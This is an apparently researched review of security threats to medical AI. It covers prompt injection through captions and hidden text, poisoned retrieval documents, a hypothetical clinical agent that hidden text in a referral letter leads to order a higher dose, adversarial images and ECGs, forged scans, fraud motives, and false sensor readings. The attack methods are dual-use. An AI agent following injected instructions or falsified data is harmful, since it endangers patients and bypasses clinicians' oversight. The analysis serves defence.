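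Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models also got many of these steps wrong, and the researchers infer that the caption disrupts perception before the model reaches a verdict. The evidence for this is weaker than for the drop in accuracy, because a model generates its steps in the same way as its verdict, and one already influenced by the caption could produce steps to match. Writing out the steps raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67%, but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

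These captions imitate the status line of a detection system and report something false. They contain no instructions, unlike Clusmann's hidden text, which specified what the model should write. If prompt injection is strictly defined as adding instructions, Zhang's attacks are closer to false data, and a filter that searched for commands would have found nothing in them.

Zhang's scenario also requires more access, because the attacker has to alter the video between the endoscopy unit and the model. Someone in that position might be able to replace the model's answer instead, as with the compromised browser. Hidden text in a file can come from someone with no access to the hospital's systems. Neither team tested a telemedicine product, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

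### Planting documents for a model to find

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The operator keeps a collection of guidelines, articles or records, usually divided into short passages. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the passages for relevance and adds the few highest-scoring ones to the prompt. This lets a chatbot use guidelines published after the model was trained.

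A planted document has to get into the collection and rank highly enough for the retriever to select it before it can affect the answer. If it can only do harm when the retriever selects it, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(harm | retrieved),

where the last term is the probability of harm once the document is in the prompt. Some papers call this attack knowledge poisoning, but it leaves the model's parameters alone, unlike the corruption of training data.

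In MPIB, Lee, Jang and Choi also tested the 13 models from their direct injection experiments on clinical questions accompanied by passages that included at least one poisoned document, such as a fake guideline update. Without defences, the rate of severe harm ranged from 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-32B to 64.1% for MMed-Llama-3-8B, and every model had a lower rate than under direct injection. When moderate harm is included, however, the rates rise to between 53.1% and 92.2%. Many of the additional failures involved misleading framing or citations rather than dangerous instructions.

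Llama-3.1-8B had a severe-harm rate of 20.3%, so if the retriever selected the planted document for one in ten relevant questions, about 2% of relevant questions would get a severely harmful answer. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and MPIB does not estimate how often this selection would happen in a working product. The measured rates are also rough. They imply only 64 poisoned cases per model, so the 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-32B is a single case. Other automatic graders also disagreed with the main one on more than a fifth of the severe-harm verdicts.

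### Orders and falsehoods

A planted document can contain instructions to the model, as in MPIB, or false information. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. A genuine chest X-ray report describes a normal-sized heart and clear lungs, while the poisoned version describes a slightly enlarged heart and faint opacities at the base of the lungs. The poisoned version reads like any other report, and a model that relies on it is using the document as its operator intended.

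In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested how far such falsehoods can mislead a model. They used 27 questions about general health treatments and 22 about Covid-19, each with an answer established from medical evidence. They gave the model one document at a time, either a helpful one, a harmful page written by people, or a text that another language model wrote to argue for the wrong answer.

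On the general questions, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% correctly with no document and 98.2% with a helpful one. The rate fell to 37.7% with a harmful human-written page and 4.4% with the most effective type of fabricated text. GPT-5 answered 81.6% correctly with no document and 2.6% with the same type of fabrication. A single persuasive document that contradicted the correct answer was enough to make both models fail most of the questions they could answer unaided.

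GPT-5 did better on Covid-19, where it still got 31.1% right with the fabricated text. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the companies focused their safety training on Covid-19 misinformation. If so, attackers would do better to target obscure remedies than well-known controversies.

A false document is most dangerous when it is the only one the model receives, because nothing contradicts it. Models were much more robust when Amirshahi and colleagues also included helpful evidence. Operators can therefore reduce the danger by making sure good sources appear alongside a false document. This may help less if the document contains instructions, since these could include an instruction to ignore the other sources.

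Orders should be easier to detect, because a document meant to supply facts has no reason to address an AI system, but clinical guidelines consist largely of instructions to start a drug, stop it or change the dose. An attacker can write an order in the same style, and a filter that removed every imperative would also remove the guideline's own instructions.

### When the model can act

An injection immediately causes a chatbot to give a wrong answer, which somebody still has to believe, whereas it can cause an agent to leak a record or alter a prescription directly. Clinics already use systems that do more than answer questions. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, cite Dragon Copilot, which drafts referral letters and record updates from conversations between patients and clinicians.

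*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in simulated record systems and gives them a fuller set of tools. The agents can read clinical notes, laboratory results and medication orders, and can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

Suppose a telemedicine clinic gives its agent the same tools. A nurse asks the agent to summarise a new referral letter about a patient with high blood pressure. An intruder at the referring practice has used hidden text in the letter to ask any AI system that reads it for a much higher dose of the patient's medicine.

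| What happens | Permission that makes it possible |
|---|---|
| The letter enters the patient's record with the hidden passage intact | Outside practices may add documents that nobody has checked |
| The agent opens the letter and receives the hidden passage with the rest | The agent may read clinical documents |
| It looks up the patient's current medicine and dose | The agent may read medication orders |
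| It submits an order for the higher dose | The agent may create medication orders |
| The order goes to the pharmacy | Orders from the agent take effect without a clinician's approval |

The nurse asked only for a summary, so the agent needed permission only to read the letter. Removing any one of the permissions it used after that would have stopped the order from reaching the pharmacy. The record system's own access control would not have stopped the order, because the agent was allowed to place orders. Access control checks who is acting, without any information about who originated the action.

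Requiring a clinician's approval helps most if the clinician looks at something other than the agent's summary. If the hidden passage also made the agent describe the higher dose as the referring doctor's recommendation, a clinician who read only the summary would have a reason to approve that dose.

A leak would work in a similar way. The agent would need permission to read the rest of the record and to send a message. In a system like PhysicianBench's, where messages go to patients, the attacker would also need access to the patient's account or a way to change the recipient. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites an experiment that used instructions on web pages to extract agents' earlier conversations with users. A medical chatbot that remembers past consultations could leak more this way than one that starts afresh each time.

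False data can also misdirect an agent without containing any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted false versions of the identifiers that web agents use to locate items on a page. This made an agent click on an item the attacker had chosen while it was summarising product reviews for a user. In a clinic, a letter with a false current dose could similarly mislead an agent that updates the medication list.

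Newer models resist indirect injection better than the early experiments suggest, at least outside medicine. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

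Those rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a clinic might notice 200 strange letters. But an attacker could test letters on her own copy of the product and send only one that worked. Some of the competition's attack strategies worked across several model families.

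### A patient who writes "mark me as urgent"

A patient describes a headache on a clinic's online intake form and adds "mark me as urgent". The AI agent that sorts the forms into a queue for the clinic moves her to the front because of those words.

This is mechanically an indirect injection, because the agent works for the clinic and a sentence in outside material, the form, changed what it did. It still seems wrong to call the patient an attacker, since the form asked her to explain what she needed and she did so openly. A receptionist would read the sentence as a request, look at the patient's symptoms and decide. The patient may ask for urgent care but not assign the category, so the system is at fault for letting her request determine it.

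A patient might paste in an invisible instruction for AI systems to give her top priority without mentioning why. She would be trying to get something the clinic would refuse if it could see what she was doing. Few people would blame her if she turned out to be seriously ill, but it would still be an attack because it prevents the clinic from comparing her fairly with the others who are waiting. If she invents chest pain instead, she is lying, but the same lie would work on a human receptionist, and it contains no instruction for a filter to find.

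Whether an instruction counts as an attack therefore depends on intent and concealment. An operator can check for concealment but can't tell a patient's intent from four visible words, and shouldn't need to. Rejecting every form that contains an instruction would turn away some of the people who most need help. The agent should instead pass the sentence on as the patient's own statement and base the category on her symptoms, and a person should check the doubtful cases. Lee, Jang and Choi found that emergency triage was consistently among the scenarios most vulnerable to direct injection, so an operator should test whether a plain request can move a patient up the queue before relying on an agent to sort it.

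## Images and recordings altered to mislead a classifier

Many medical models are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph of a mole or a recording of a heartbeat and return a label, such as benign or malignant, usually with a probability. Hidden text doesn't mislead these models because they don't process text, but an attacker can mislead them with an adversarial example, which is an image or recording altered with changes that are usually too small for people to notice.

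### How invisible changes add up

With the model's parameters θ fixed, the attacker changes the input x to increase the loss L, a number that measures how far the output is from the true label y. She looks for the change d that

maximises L(f(x + d; θ), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i,

where e is a limit small enough that people don't notice the change. In a heart recording, each dᵢ alters one voltage measurement instead of one pixel. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same x + d for models that answer in words, where the attack succeeds if the answer differs significantly from the expected one.

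A simple linear model shows how tiny changes to each pixel can change a classifier's answer. Suppose an image of a mole has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and classifies the mole as malignant if the total is above zero. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 add 1.0. A mole that scored −0.6 now scores +0.4 and is classified as malignant, although no pixel has changed by more than about three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

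Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect on the score. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. The gap widens in larger images. With four times as many pixels of the same weight, the attacker's shift quadruples but the typical random shift only doubles.

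Modern classifiers behave approximately linearly for very small changes to their input. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by e, the maximum allowed, in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

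### What the attacker needs to know

Calculating the gradient directly requires full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. An attacker with only query access can estimate it by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. In the linear example, the attacker could learn every weight by submitting the original image and then 10,000 copies, each with a different pixel changed. Other methods need fewer queries, but an attacker learns less from each query if the product returns only a label instead of a probability, and an operator might notice thousands of uploads of the same mole.

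An attacker can avoid these queries with a transfer attack. She trains or downloads a substitute model, makes an adversarial example for it, and submits that example to the real product. This often works because models trained for similar tasks rely on similar features of an image. She doesn't need the product's parameters, but she can't be sure the attack will work on it until she tries.

### Early tests on images and heart recordings

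Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested full-knowledge and transfer attacks on three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up skin images. The researchers ran PGD for 20 steps with e = 0.02 and also tried adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns pasted over part of the image. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

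| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Invisible change, full knowledge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invisible change, transfer | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

Each task had only two possible answers, so the attacks with full knowledge made the models far less accurate than random guessing. The models' average confidence remained above 90% on the transferred invisible changes, so a clinician could not rely on a low probability as a warning. The transfer results probably overstate what a real attacker could do, because the substitute had the same architecture as the model under attack. A real attacker might have to guess the architecture, although Finlayson and colleagues point out that most published medical image models were built from a few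 standard designs.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, made the attack widely known. Its main illustration is an image of a mole that a model rated benign with more than 99% confidence. After an invisible change to the image, the model rated the mole malignant with 100% confidence.

Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, matter more for remote care because people record them at home with watches and patches. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that sorts short recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) left square steps in the trace that a heart would not produce, so the team smoothed the altered trace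 by averaging each change with those at neighbouring points.

According to the study's preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), the attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class. When asked to pick out the altered recording in a pair, they succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD but only 62% with the smooth version, where guessing would give 50%. The 74% figure covers all the categories, although Medical Xpress (2020) describes it as normal recordings misread as atrial fibrillation. Misreading atrial fibrillation as normal may be more dangerous than the reverse, since the patient may miss treatment that prevents a stroke.

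Han and colleagues added random noise to the altered recordings, smoothed them, and could still produce misclassified versions of 87.6%, so slight disturbances did not reliably correct the errors. But they had full knowledge of the network, and they changed stored files rather than signals being sent from a patient's watch.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer medical products often build on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven such models for microscope images of tissue. They calculated one faint noise pattern using a model called UNI2-h, then added it to images not used in the calculation.

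The task was to sort small patches of bowel tissue into nine types. Adding the pattern reduced accuracy with UNI2-h to 12.3%, little better than guessing. The pattern also worked on models not used to design it, reducing accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. On images from a different collection, it reduced accuracy by about 20% across the models.

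A fixed pattern is more practical for an attacker than one calculated separately for each image, because malicious software on a scanner's computer could add it to every file without running a model. However, the pattern scrambles the features that the foundation model extracts rather than steering them towards a chosen diagnosis, so it would suit a saboteur better than someone who wants a particular patient's biopsy to look benign. The experiment also used small patches, and a product that combines thousands of them into one diagnosis might respond differently.

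In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried to make vision-language models give plausible but wrong diagnoses by altering only the background of an image, not the diseased area. They used four openly available models as substitutes for the models they wanted to mislead. The changes made the substitutes represent the background as if it matched a target containing a false diagnosis. They then gave the altered images to six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. In one example, a report of a possible brain tumour became a report of a normal scan.

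It is hard to say how often this would happen. In most tests, a language model scored how successfully the attack had changed the diagnosis, giving higher scores to subtle, plausible errors. The attack scored about 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.75 against the open model Qwen2.5-VL, but these are not error rates. The main comparison also has no scores for unaltered images, so some of the apparent success may be ordinary mistakes. For GPT-5, the paper's text gives the best earlier attack 0.225 on a combined measure of success and image quality, but the table lists higher values for earlier attacks. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, which is easier to interpret, the attack made one medical model, BioMedLLaMA-Vision, choose the wrong class more than 90% of the time.

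The main experiment limited changes to 16/255, or about 6% of the full brightness range, which a careful viewer might notice on a plain background. The attack transfers less well when the change is harder to see. With a quarter of that limit, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.74 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Attacks are still much easier with full knowledge of the model. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that medical vision-language models with standard fine-tuning fell to about 25% accuracy under PGD, despite doing well on unaltered images. Models trained on adversarial examples, a defence discussed later, remained much more accurate. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how many queries an outsider would need to attack a working medical product, so these tests don't show how hard a query-only attack would be in practice.

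### Forged scans that also deceive radiologists

A radiologist should still reach the right diagnosis from an adversarial example, because the alteration doesn't noticeably change what the image shows, whereas a forgery does. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues added lung tumours to CT scans of healthy people and removed them from scans of patients. They trained one generative network to fill a gap in a scan with a cancerous nodule and another to fill it with nearly clear lung, using the surrounding tissue as a guide.

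Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were forgeries. According to the paper's summary, they found cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and gave a healthy diagnosis for 94% of those with removed tumours. The detailed results imply 90% for the removals (81 of 90 readings). After the researchers explained the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals. In the first trial, an automatic cancer detector was fooled by all 30 additions and, according to the detailed results, by 26 of the 30 removals, although the paper's text describes it as completely fooled.

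The forger did not need to know how the detector worked, because the false tumour looked like a tumour to any competent reader. A second opinion from a radiologist is therefore a poor check on a convincing forgery, although it is a good check on an adversarial example. A new scan of the patient, or a comparison with a trusted copy of the original file, can expose both.

Image generators also make it harder to distinguish misleading a classifier from forging an image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses one to produce plausible X-rays that mislead a classifier, and warns that tests based only on gradients may underestimate a product's weaknesses. The paper leaves structured scoring by radiologists to future work. That scoring matters because, if the generator has also changed the visible disease, the classifier's new answer may be correct for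 the altered image.

### Poor lighting and ordinary noise

A photograph of a mole taken in a dim bathroom can also produce a wrong label. The shadows may change the pixels far more than an adversarial example would, but nobody chose them to mislead the model. Heart recordings have similar problems, and *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* notes that noise and interference affect the judgements of both clinicians and models.

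Such faults probably cause errors in home photographs much more often than attacks do, and current models still handle them poorly. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five vision-language models with 40 kinds of image disturbance. On questions about the images, the medical models' performance dropped by less than 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's dropped by 54%. A model that handles these faults well can still be vulnerable to attack.

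An app can ask for a second photograph, and a sharper or better-lit one will often correct an accidental error. A retake won't help if malicious software alters every upload, or if the patient wants a particular answer and keeps trying. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that just rotating an image to a chosen angle can fool a classifier. Without doing any mathematics or editing the image, a person could take 20 pictures of her mole from different angles and submit the one that gets the label she wants.

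### Fraud as a motive

Finlayson's team suggests in *Science* that the motive for attacking a diagnostic model would be money. Many US doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers use software to decide which claims to pay. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm melanoma before paying for a mole's removal, a dishonest dermatologist could make benign moles register as malignant and profit from needless surgery. Finlayson told Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person", and he doubts that murder is a likely motive.

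There is strong evidence that people manipulate claims for money. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one performed. In a less clear-cut case they describe, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination, and to bill for its component diseases instead. The team's 2018 paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. His case is good evidence of the financial motive, but he didn't need to deceive an image classifier.

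The argument also holds only if insurers make payment depend on such a classifier. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues called this seemingly inevitable, and in 2019 they reported that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof. Neither paper names an insurer that paid or refused claims based on an image model's output. An invisible change earns the dermatologist nothing if a person makes the decision or nobody checks the image.

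A fraudster can get access to the file more easily than a hacker can. Medical Xpress reports that Han and colleagues thought an outsider would struggle to get the direct access their attack requires. An outsider would need a weak point, such as the retinal camera used with IDx-DR. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this camera comes with a computer running Windows 7, an operating system with known vulnerabilities. The dishonest dermatologist, by contrast, owns the camera and sends the file himself. A telemedicine patient who photographs her own skin has the same opportunity to alter the image.

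But someone who can alter the file has simpler options than an imperceptible change.

| Method | Deceives a person who checks the image? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Send another patient's melanoma | Yes | Comparison with the patient's earlier images or with past claims |
| Forge a melanoma in the image | Yes, if done well | Examination of the patient, or a trusted copy of the original |
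| Make an invisible change | No, unless the case is borderline | A person looking at the image, or a trusted copy of the original |
| Retake the photograph until the model agrees | No, unless the case is borderline | A record of every attempt |

Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to start by sending insurers other patients' images. Retinas, X-rays and patches of skin can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could learn to detect the swap. An invisible change to the patient's own image would preserve those features and pass that check.

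This answers the objection only in part. The altered picture still shows a benign mole, which gives an auditor reason to question the claim, whereas a swapped or forged picture of a melanoma would support it. The invisible change works better for borderline moles, because dermatologists already disagree about them. But a different camera angle may be enough to mislead the classifier about a borderline mole, and it would not look suspicious. Adversarial noise is almost impossible to explain as an accident, so an insurer that obtained the original file would have strong evidence of fraud.

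An imperceptible change is therefore most useful to a clinic that submits many borderline claims to an automatic system, where identity is checked but people rarely see the images. Software could alter every file in the same way, so the clinic would not have to find a matching melanoma or forge a convincing one. It would still need the insurer's model or a good substitute, and it would have to wait until the insurer paid or refused its claims to learn whether the attack had transferred. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such sophisticated attack in health care.

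Insurers and drug companies could have similar motives. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model finds disease could alter images of mild cases so that the model classified them as healthy. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment in a trial so that an algorithm measured smaller tumours. If the regulator accepted the algorithm's measurements alone, the company could even publish the scans, because the alteration would not be visible to the eye. A radiologist who remeasured the tumours would still find them at their original size.

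## False readings from connected medical devices

In false data injection, an attacker feeds a model readings that do not match the patient's true state, and the model may work as its developers intended. With an adversarial example, the error lies in the model, so a person looking at the same input can usually still see the right answer. If a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL but her monitor reads 210, even a perfect model would forecast a high level, and so would a specialist who had only that reading.

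If the true value is g and the attacker adds an error a, the model receives x = g + a. An adversarial example uses a small a, chosen to exploit the model's parameters. False data injection usually uses a large a, which harms the patient because the reading is so far from the true value. Some attacks fall in between. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) included tests that changed glucose readings by at most 20 mg/dL, which is close to the target model's own average error (12.8 mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 23.6 for 60 minutes). A better model might resist changes that small, but it would not help the patient whose monitor falsely shows 210 mg/dL.

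### Radio interference at the sensor

An attacker can falsify a reading as early as the sensor. Many sensors turn a physical quantity into a voltage, often a few thousandths of a volt, which an amplifier enlarges and a converter turns into numbers. The wires also act as antennas. In signal injection by radio, the attacker's transmission induces a false voltage in them, which the amplifier enlarges along with the real signal. Digital circuits are much harder to disturb because the voltages for a 0 and a 1 differ by about a volt. Encryption does not help, since the reading is already false when the device encrypts it.

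*Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) measured how close an attacker would have to get to a heart device to stop its pacing with a false signal. The tests covered one pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. These devices send the heart a small pulse when they sense no natural beat, so a false beat can make them withhold a pulse the patient needs. The transmitter was an audio amplifier with an estimated output of 10 watts, connected to a simple wire antenna that radiated much less than that. The table gives the median of the greatest distances at which the false signal stopped the pacing.

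| Device | Open air | Only the lead tips in salt water | Inside a synthetic body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Adapta (pacemaker) | 1.40 m | 3 cm | Untested |
| Medtronic InSync Sentry (defibrillator) | 1.57 m | 5 cm | 8 cm |
| Boston Scientific Cognis 100-D (defibrillator) | 1.34 m | Untested | Untested |
| St. Jude Promote (defibrillator) | 0.68 m | Untested | Untested |

The signal stopped none of the devices when they and their leads were completely under salt water, which conducts electricity roughly as the body does. The synthetic body had artificial tissue and circulating salt water, and a cardiologist threaded the lead into its model heart as in a real patient. The result from the synthetic body rests on only two trials and is slightly worse than the "under 5 cm" in the paper's abstract. A signal imitating a dangerous heart rhythm, sent from 1.67 m away in open air, also made the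 InSync Sentry deliver a shock. The other two defibrillators gave no shock, and this attack failed in salt water.

An attacker with this equipment would therefore have to bring an antenna within a few centimetres of an implanted lead, and anyone that close could hurt the patient by simpler means. Foo Kune and colleagues did not believe their results revealed an urgent public health risk, and the measurements support that view. A stronger transmitter would reach further, but in open space doubling the distance takes four times the power, and the low-frequency fields that affect heart devices generally weaken even faster. The devices with a known date were from 2005 to 2007, so newer ones may behave differently.

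Sensors outside the body have no tissue to shield them. The team also connected an external ECG monitor to a simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. They transmitted an imitation heartbeat, and after a minute or two the monitor reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. At home, a false reading like that could suppress a lifesaving alarm. But the researchers had disconnected two of the leads and placed them within 5 cm of the antenna to make up for a weak transmitter, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on a patient with all the leads attached.

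Consumer electronics were easier targets because many lack the filters found in medical devices. The team put false sounds into microphones from up to 1 to 2 m away using less than 100 milliwatts, a hundredth of the amplifier's output in the cardiac tests. The targets included webcams and a Bluetooth headset, types of devices that patients also use for video consultations.

Later papers give different impressions of how practical such attacks are. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) says that attackers can use commercial signal generators, amplifiers and antennas, and essentially have to tune only the frequency and power. *PowerRadio* (2024) stresses that wireless signals weaken sharply with distance, that metal enclosures easily block them, and that long-range attacks may need something like the microwave weapons used against drones.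 These accounts are compatible if the attacker is close. Stressing the limits of wireless attacks also supports *PowerRadio*'s case for its own method, which sends the interference through power cables and worked from 15 m away. That method might reach a bedside monitor plugged into the wall, but presumably not a battery-powered glucose sensor on the patient's arm.

The evidence of physical attacks on glucose sensors is weaker. Elnawawy and colleagues say glucose monitors are susceptible to electromagnetic attacks, but the study they cite concerns radiation from ordinary mobile phones, which made home meters less accurate. Making a meter inaccurate is much easier than making it report a specific value such as 210. Sensors that don't measure the patient can also cause a wrong dose. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues in Modern Healthcare Systems* (2020) describes an attack on an infusion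 pump's infrared drop sensor. An external signal stopped the sensor from responding to changes, and the pump delivered too much or too little fluid.

### From the firmware to the cloud

An attacker can change a reading at several points after the sensor produces it. These points differ in what the attacker needs and in whether an investigator could later find the true value.

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | Where the true reading survives |
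|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A source of interference near the patient | Nowhere in the system |
| Device firmware | A flaw in the device's built-in software | Possibly nowhere, if the firmware also falsifies the device's memory |
| Radio link | Equipment within range of the device | The device's memory |
| Phone app | Malicious software on the phone, or the phone itself | The device's memory |
| Connection to the cloud | Control of the home router or another part of the network | The device's memory and the phone |

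Checking the meter's memory against the cloud record exposes tampering on the Bluetooth link. It would not reveal interference at the sensor, because both records would contain the same false value. A new blood test can show that the sensor is wrong now, but not what the patient's glucose was during last week's overdose.

Flawed firmware is more useful to an attacker than radio interference because it can produce an exact false value and keep doing so after the attacker leaves. Elnawawy and colleagues cite research that found such flaws in commercial glucose meters. A vendor could also sell a monitor with hidden functions in its firmware.

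Many continuous glucose monitors send their values over Bluetooth without encryption, according to *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). Bluetooth's short range limits attackers to people nearby, such as neighbours, visitors or hospital staff. Some flaws, such as a known weakness in Medtronic's Conexus protocol, affect one maker's products, while a flaw in Bluetooth itself can affect devices from many makers.

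An attacker using malicious software on a phone can act from any distance. Elnawawy and colleagues expect attackers to succeed more often, with the same or smaller changes to the readings, if they can see both the commands sent to the insulin pump and the phone's log of meals and doses.

Mitra and colleagues describe an attack on the last link, between the home and the cloud. An intruder exploits a weak router and alters glucose data on its way to the insulin-dosing system d-Nav, which leads the patient to inject, or a pump to deliver, an overdose. They did not test the attack in an experiment. Elnawawy and colleagues had found no known flaw in the sensors compatible with d-Nav, but this attack needs only a weak router, which d-Nav's maker neither chose nor supplied. The hospital equivalent is the gateway that collects readings from the devices on a ward. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) points out that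 an attacker who controls the gateway can keep injecting false data without going near the monitors or the patients.

### The glucose experiment

The most detailed test of how false readings affect a medical model is the 2024 study by Elnawawy and colleagues, who targeted a published neural network for forecasting glucose. They used eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, with about 2,500 readings per person set aside for testing. They attacked a separate model for each patient and one trained on all six.

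The attacker could change only the readings from the continuous glucose monitor, though she could also see finger-prick results, carbohydrates and insulin doses on the patient's phone. The paper presents this as an attack through a known Bluetooth flaw, but the team intercepted no Bluetooth traffic. The team assumed that an attacker could do so and changed the values in the recorded data.

A program called URET searched for false readings that would push the forecast up. It could use values from 125 to 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and from 180 to 499 mg/dL for one who had eaten. The lower limits are the team's thresholds for high glucose in each state, and 499 was the highest value in the dataset. An attack succeeded if the model forecast high glucose for a patient whose level was normal or low. The table shows the success rates for the least and most vulnerable patients.

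| True glucose | When | Least vulnerable patient | Most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100.0% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100.0% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100.0% |

Elnawawy and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker still needs the model's outputs because URET ranks candidate readings by their effect on the model's error. An attacker with her own account could get outputs from a model that all patients share, but a model trained on one patient's data would be harder to query. The study also does not establish how long she would need to keep falsifying the readings.

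The success rates are a poor measure of the model's performance, because even a perfect model would often "fail" this test. If a monitor reports 250 after a meal, a forecast of high glucose is usually correct. Where the attack failed, the model may have relied more on data the attacker could not change, such as a recent insulin dose. The rates also count forecasts rather than harm to patients, because the team did not calculate insulin doses or simulate their effect on the body.

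The differences between patients may matter more. The team suggested that some patients' richer histories had produced models that were harder to attack. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues added six more patients and sorted all 12 by how strongly the attack affected them. Two of the three less vulnerable patients had the highest proportion of normal readings, and a patient from the more vulnerable group had the lowest. A detector trained on everyone's data also missed more of the false readings for her than for one of the less vulnerable patients, because high values were already common in her record. The pattern is tentative with only 12 patients, but if it holds, people with the least stable glucose are the easiest to attack and the hardest to protect, and they probably depend most on such a system.

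Vulnerability also depends on the patient's state. One patient was the hardest to attack when her glucose was low but was in the more vulnerable group overall.

### Heart rate, oxygen and cameras

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues extended the method to two models that use hospital records, one to predict whether a patient will die and the other to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The attacker fed the mortality model false pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute and the sepsis model false heart rates of 120 to 140.

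The pacemaker range is doubtful, although the team describes all of these ranges as clinically plausible. The highest rate in the dataset was 130, so a simple upper limit could have caught every false value. A heart rate of 130 is much harder to dismiss, since fever or exertion can cause it. These were also intensive-care and emergency patients, with staff nearby to check a pulse by hand, whereas a patient at home may have nobody to do that.

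Published research on false oxygen readings describes possible attacks more than it measures their success. *DSTAN-Med* lists wireless pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a finger, among the devices whose radio signals an attacker could imitate. An attacker might also deceive the optical sensor directly. *HHK* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on using liquid crystal to simulate a heartbeat for this kind of sensor.

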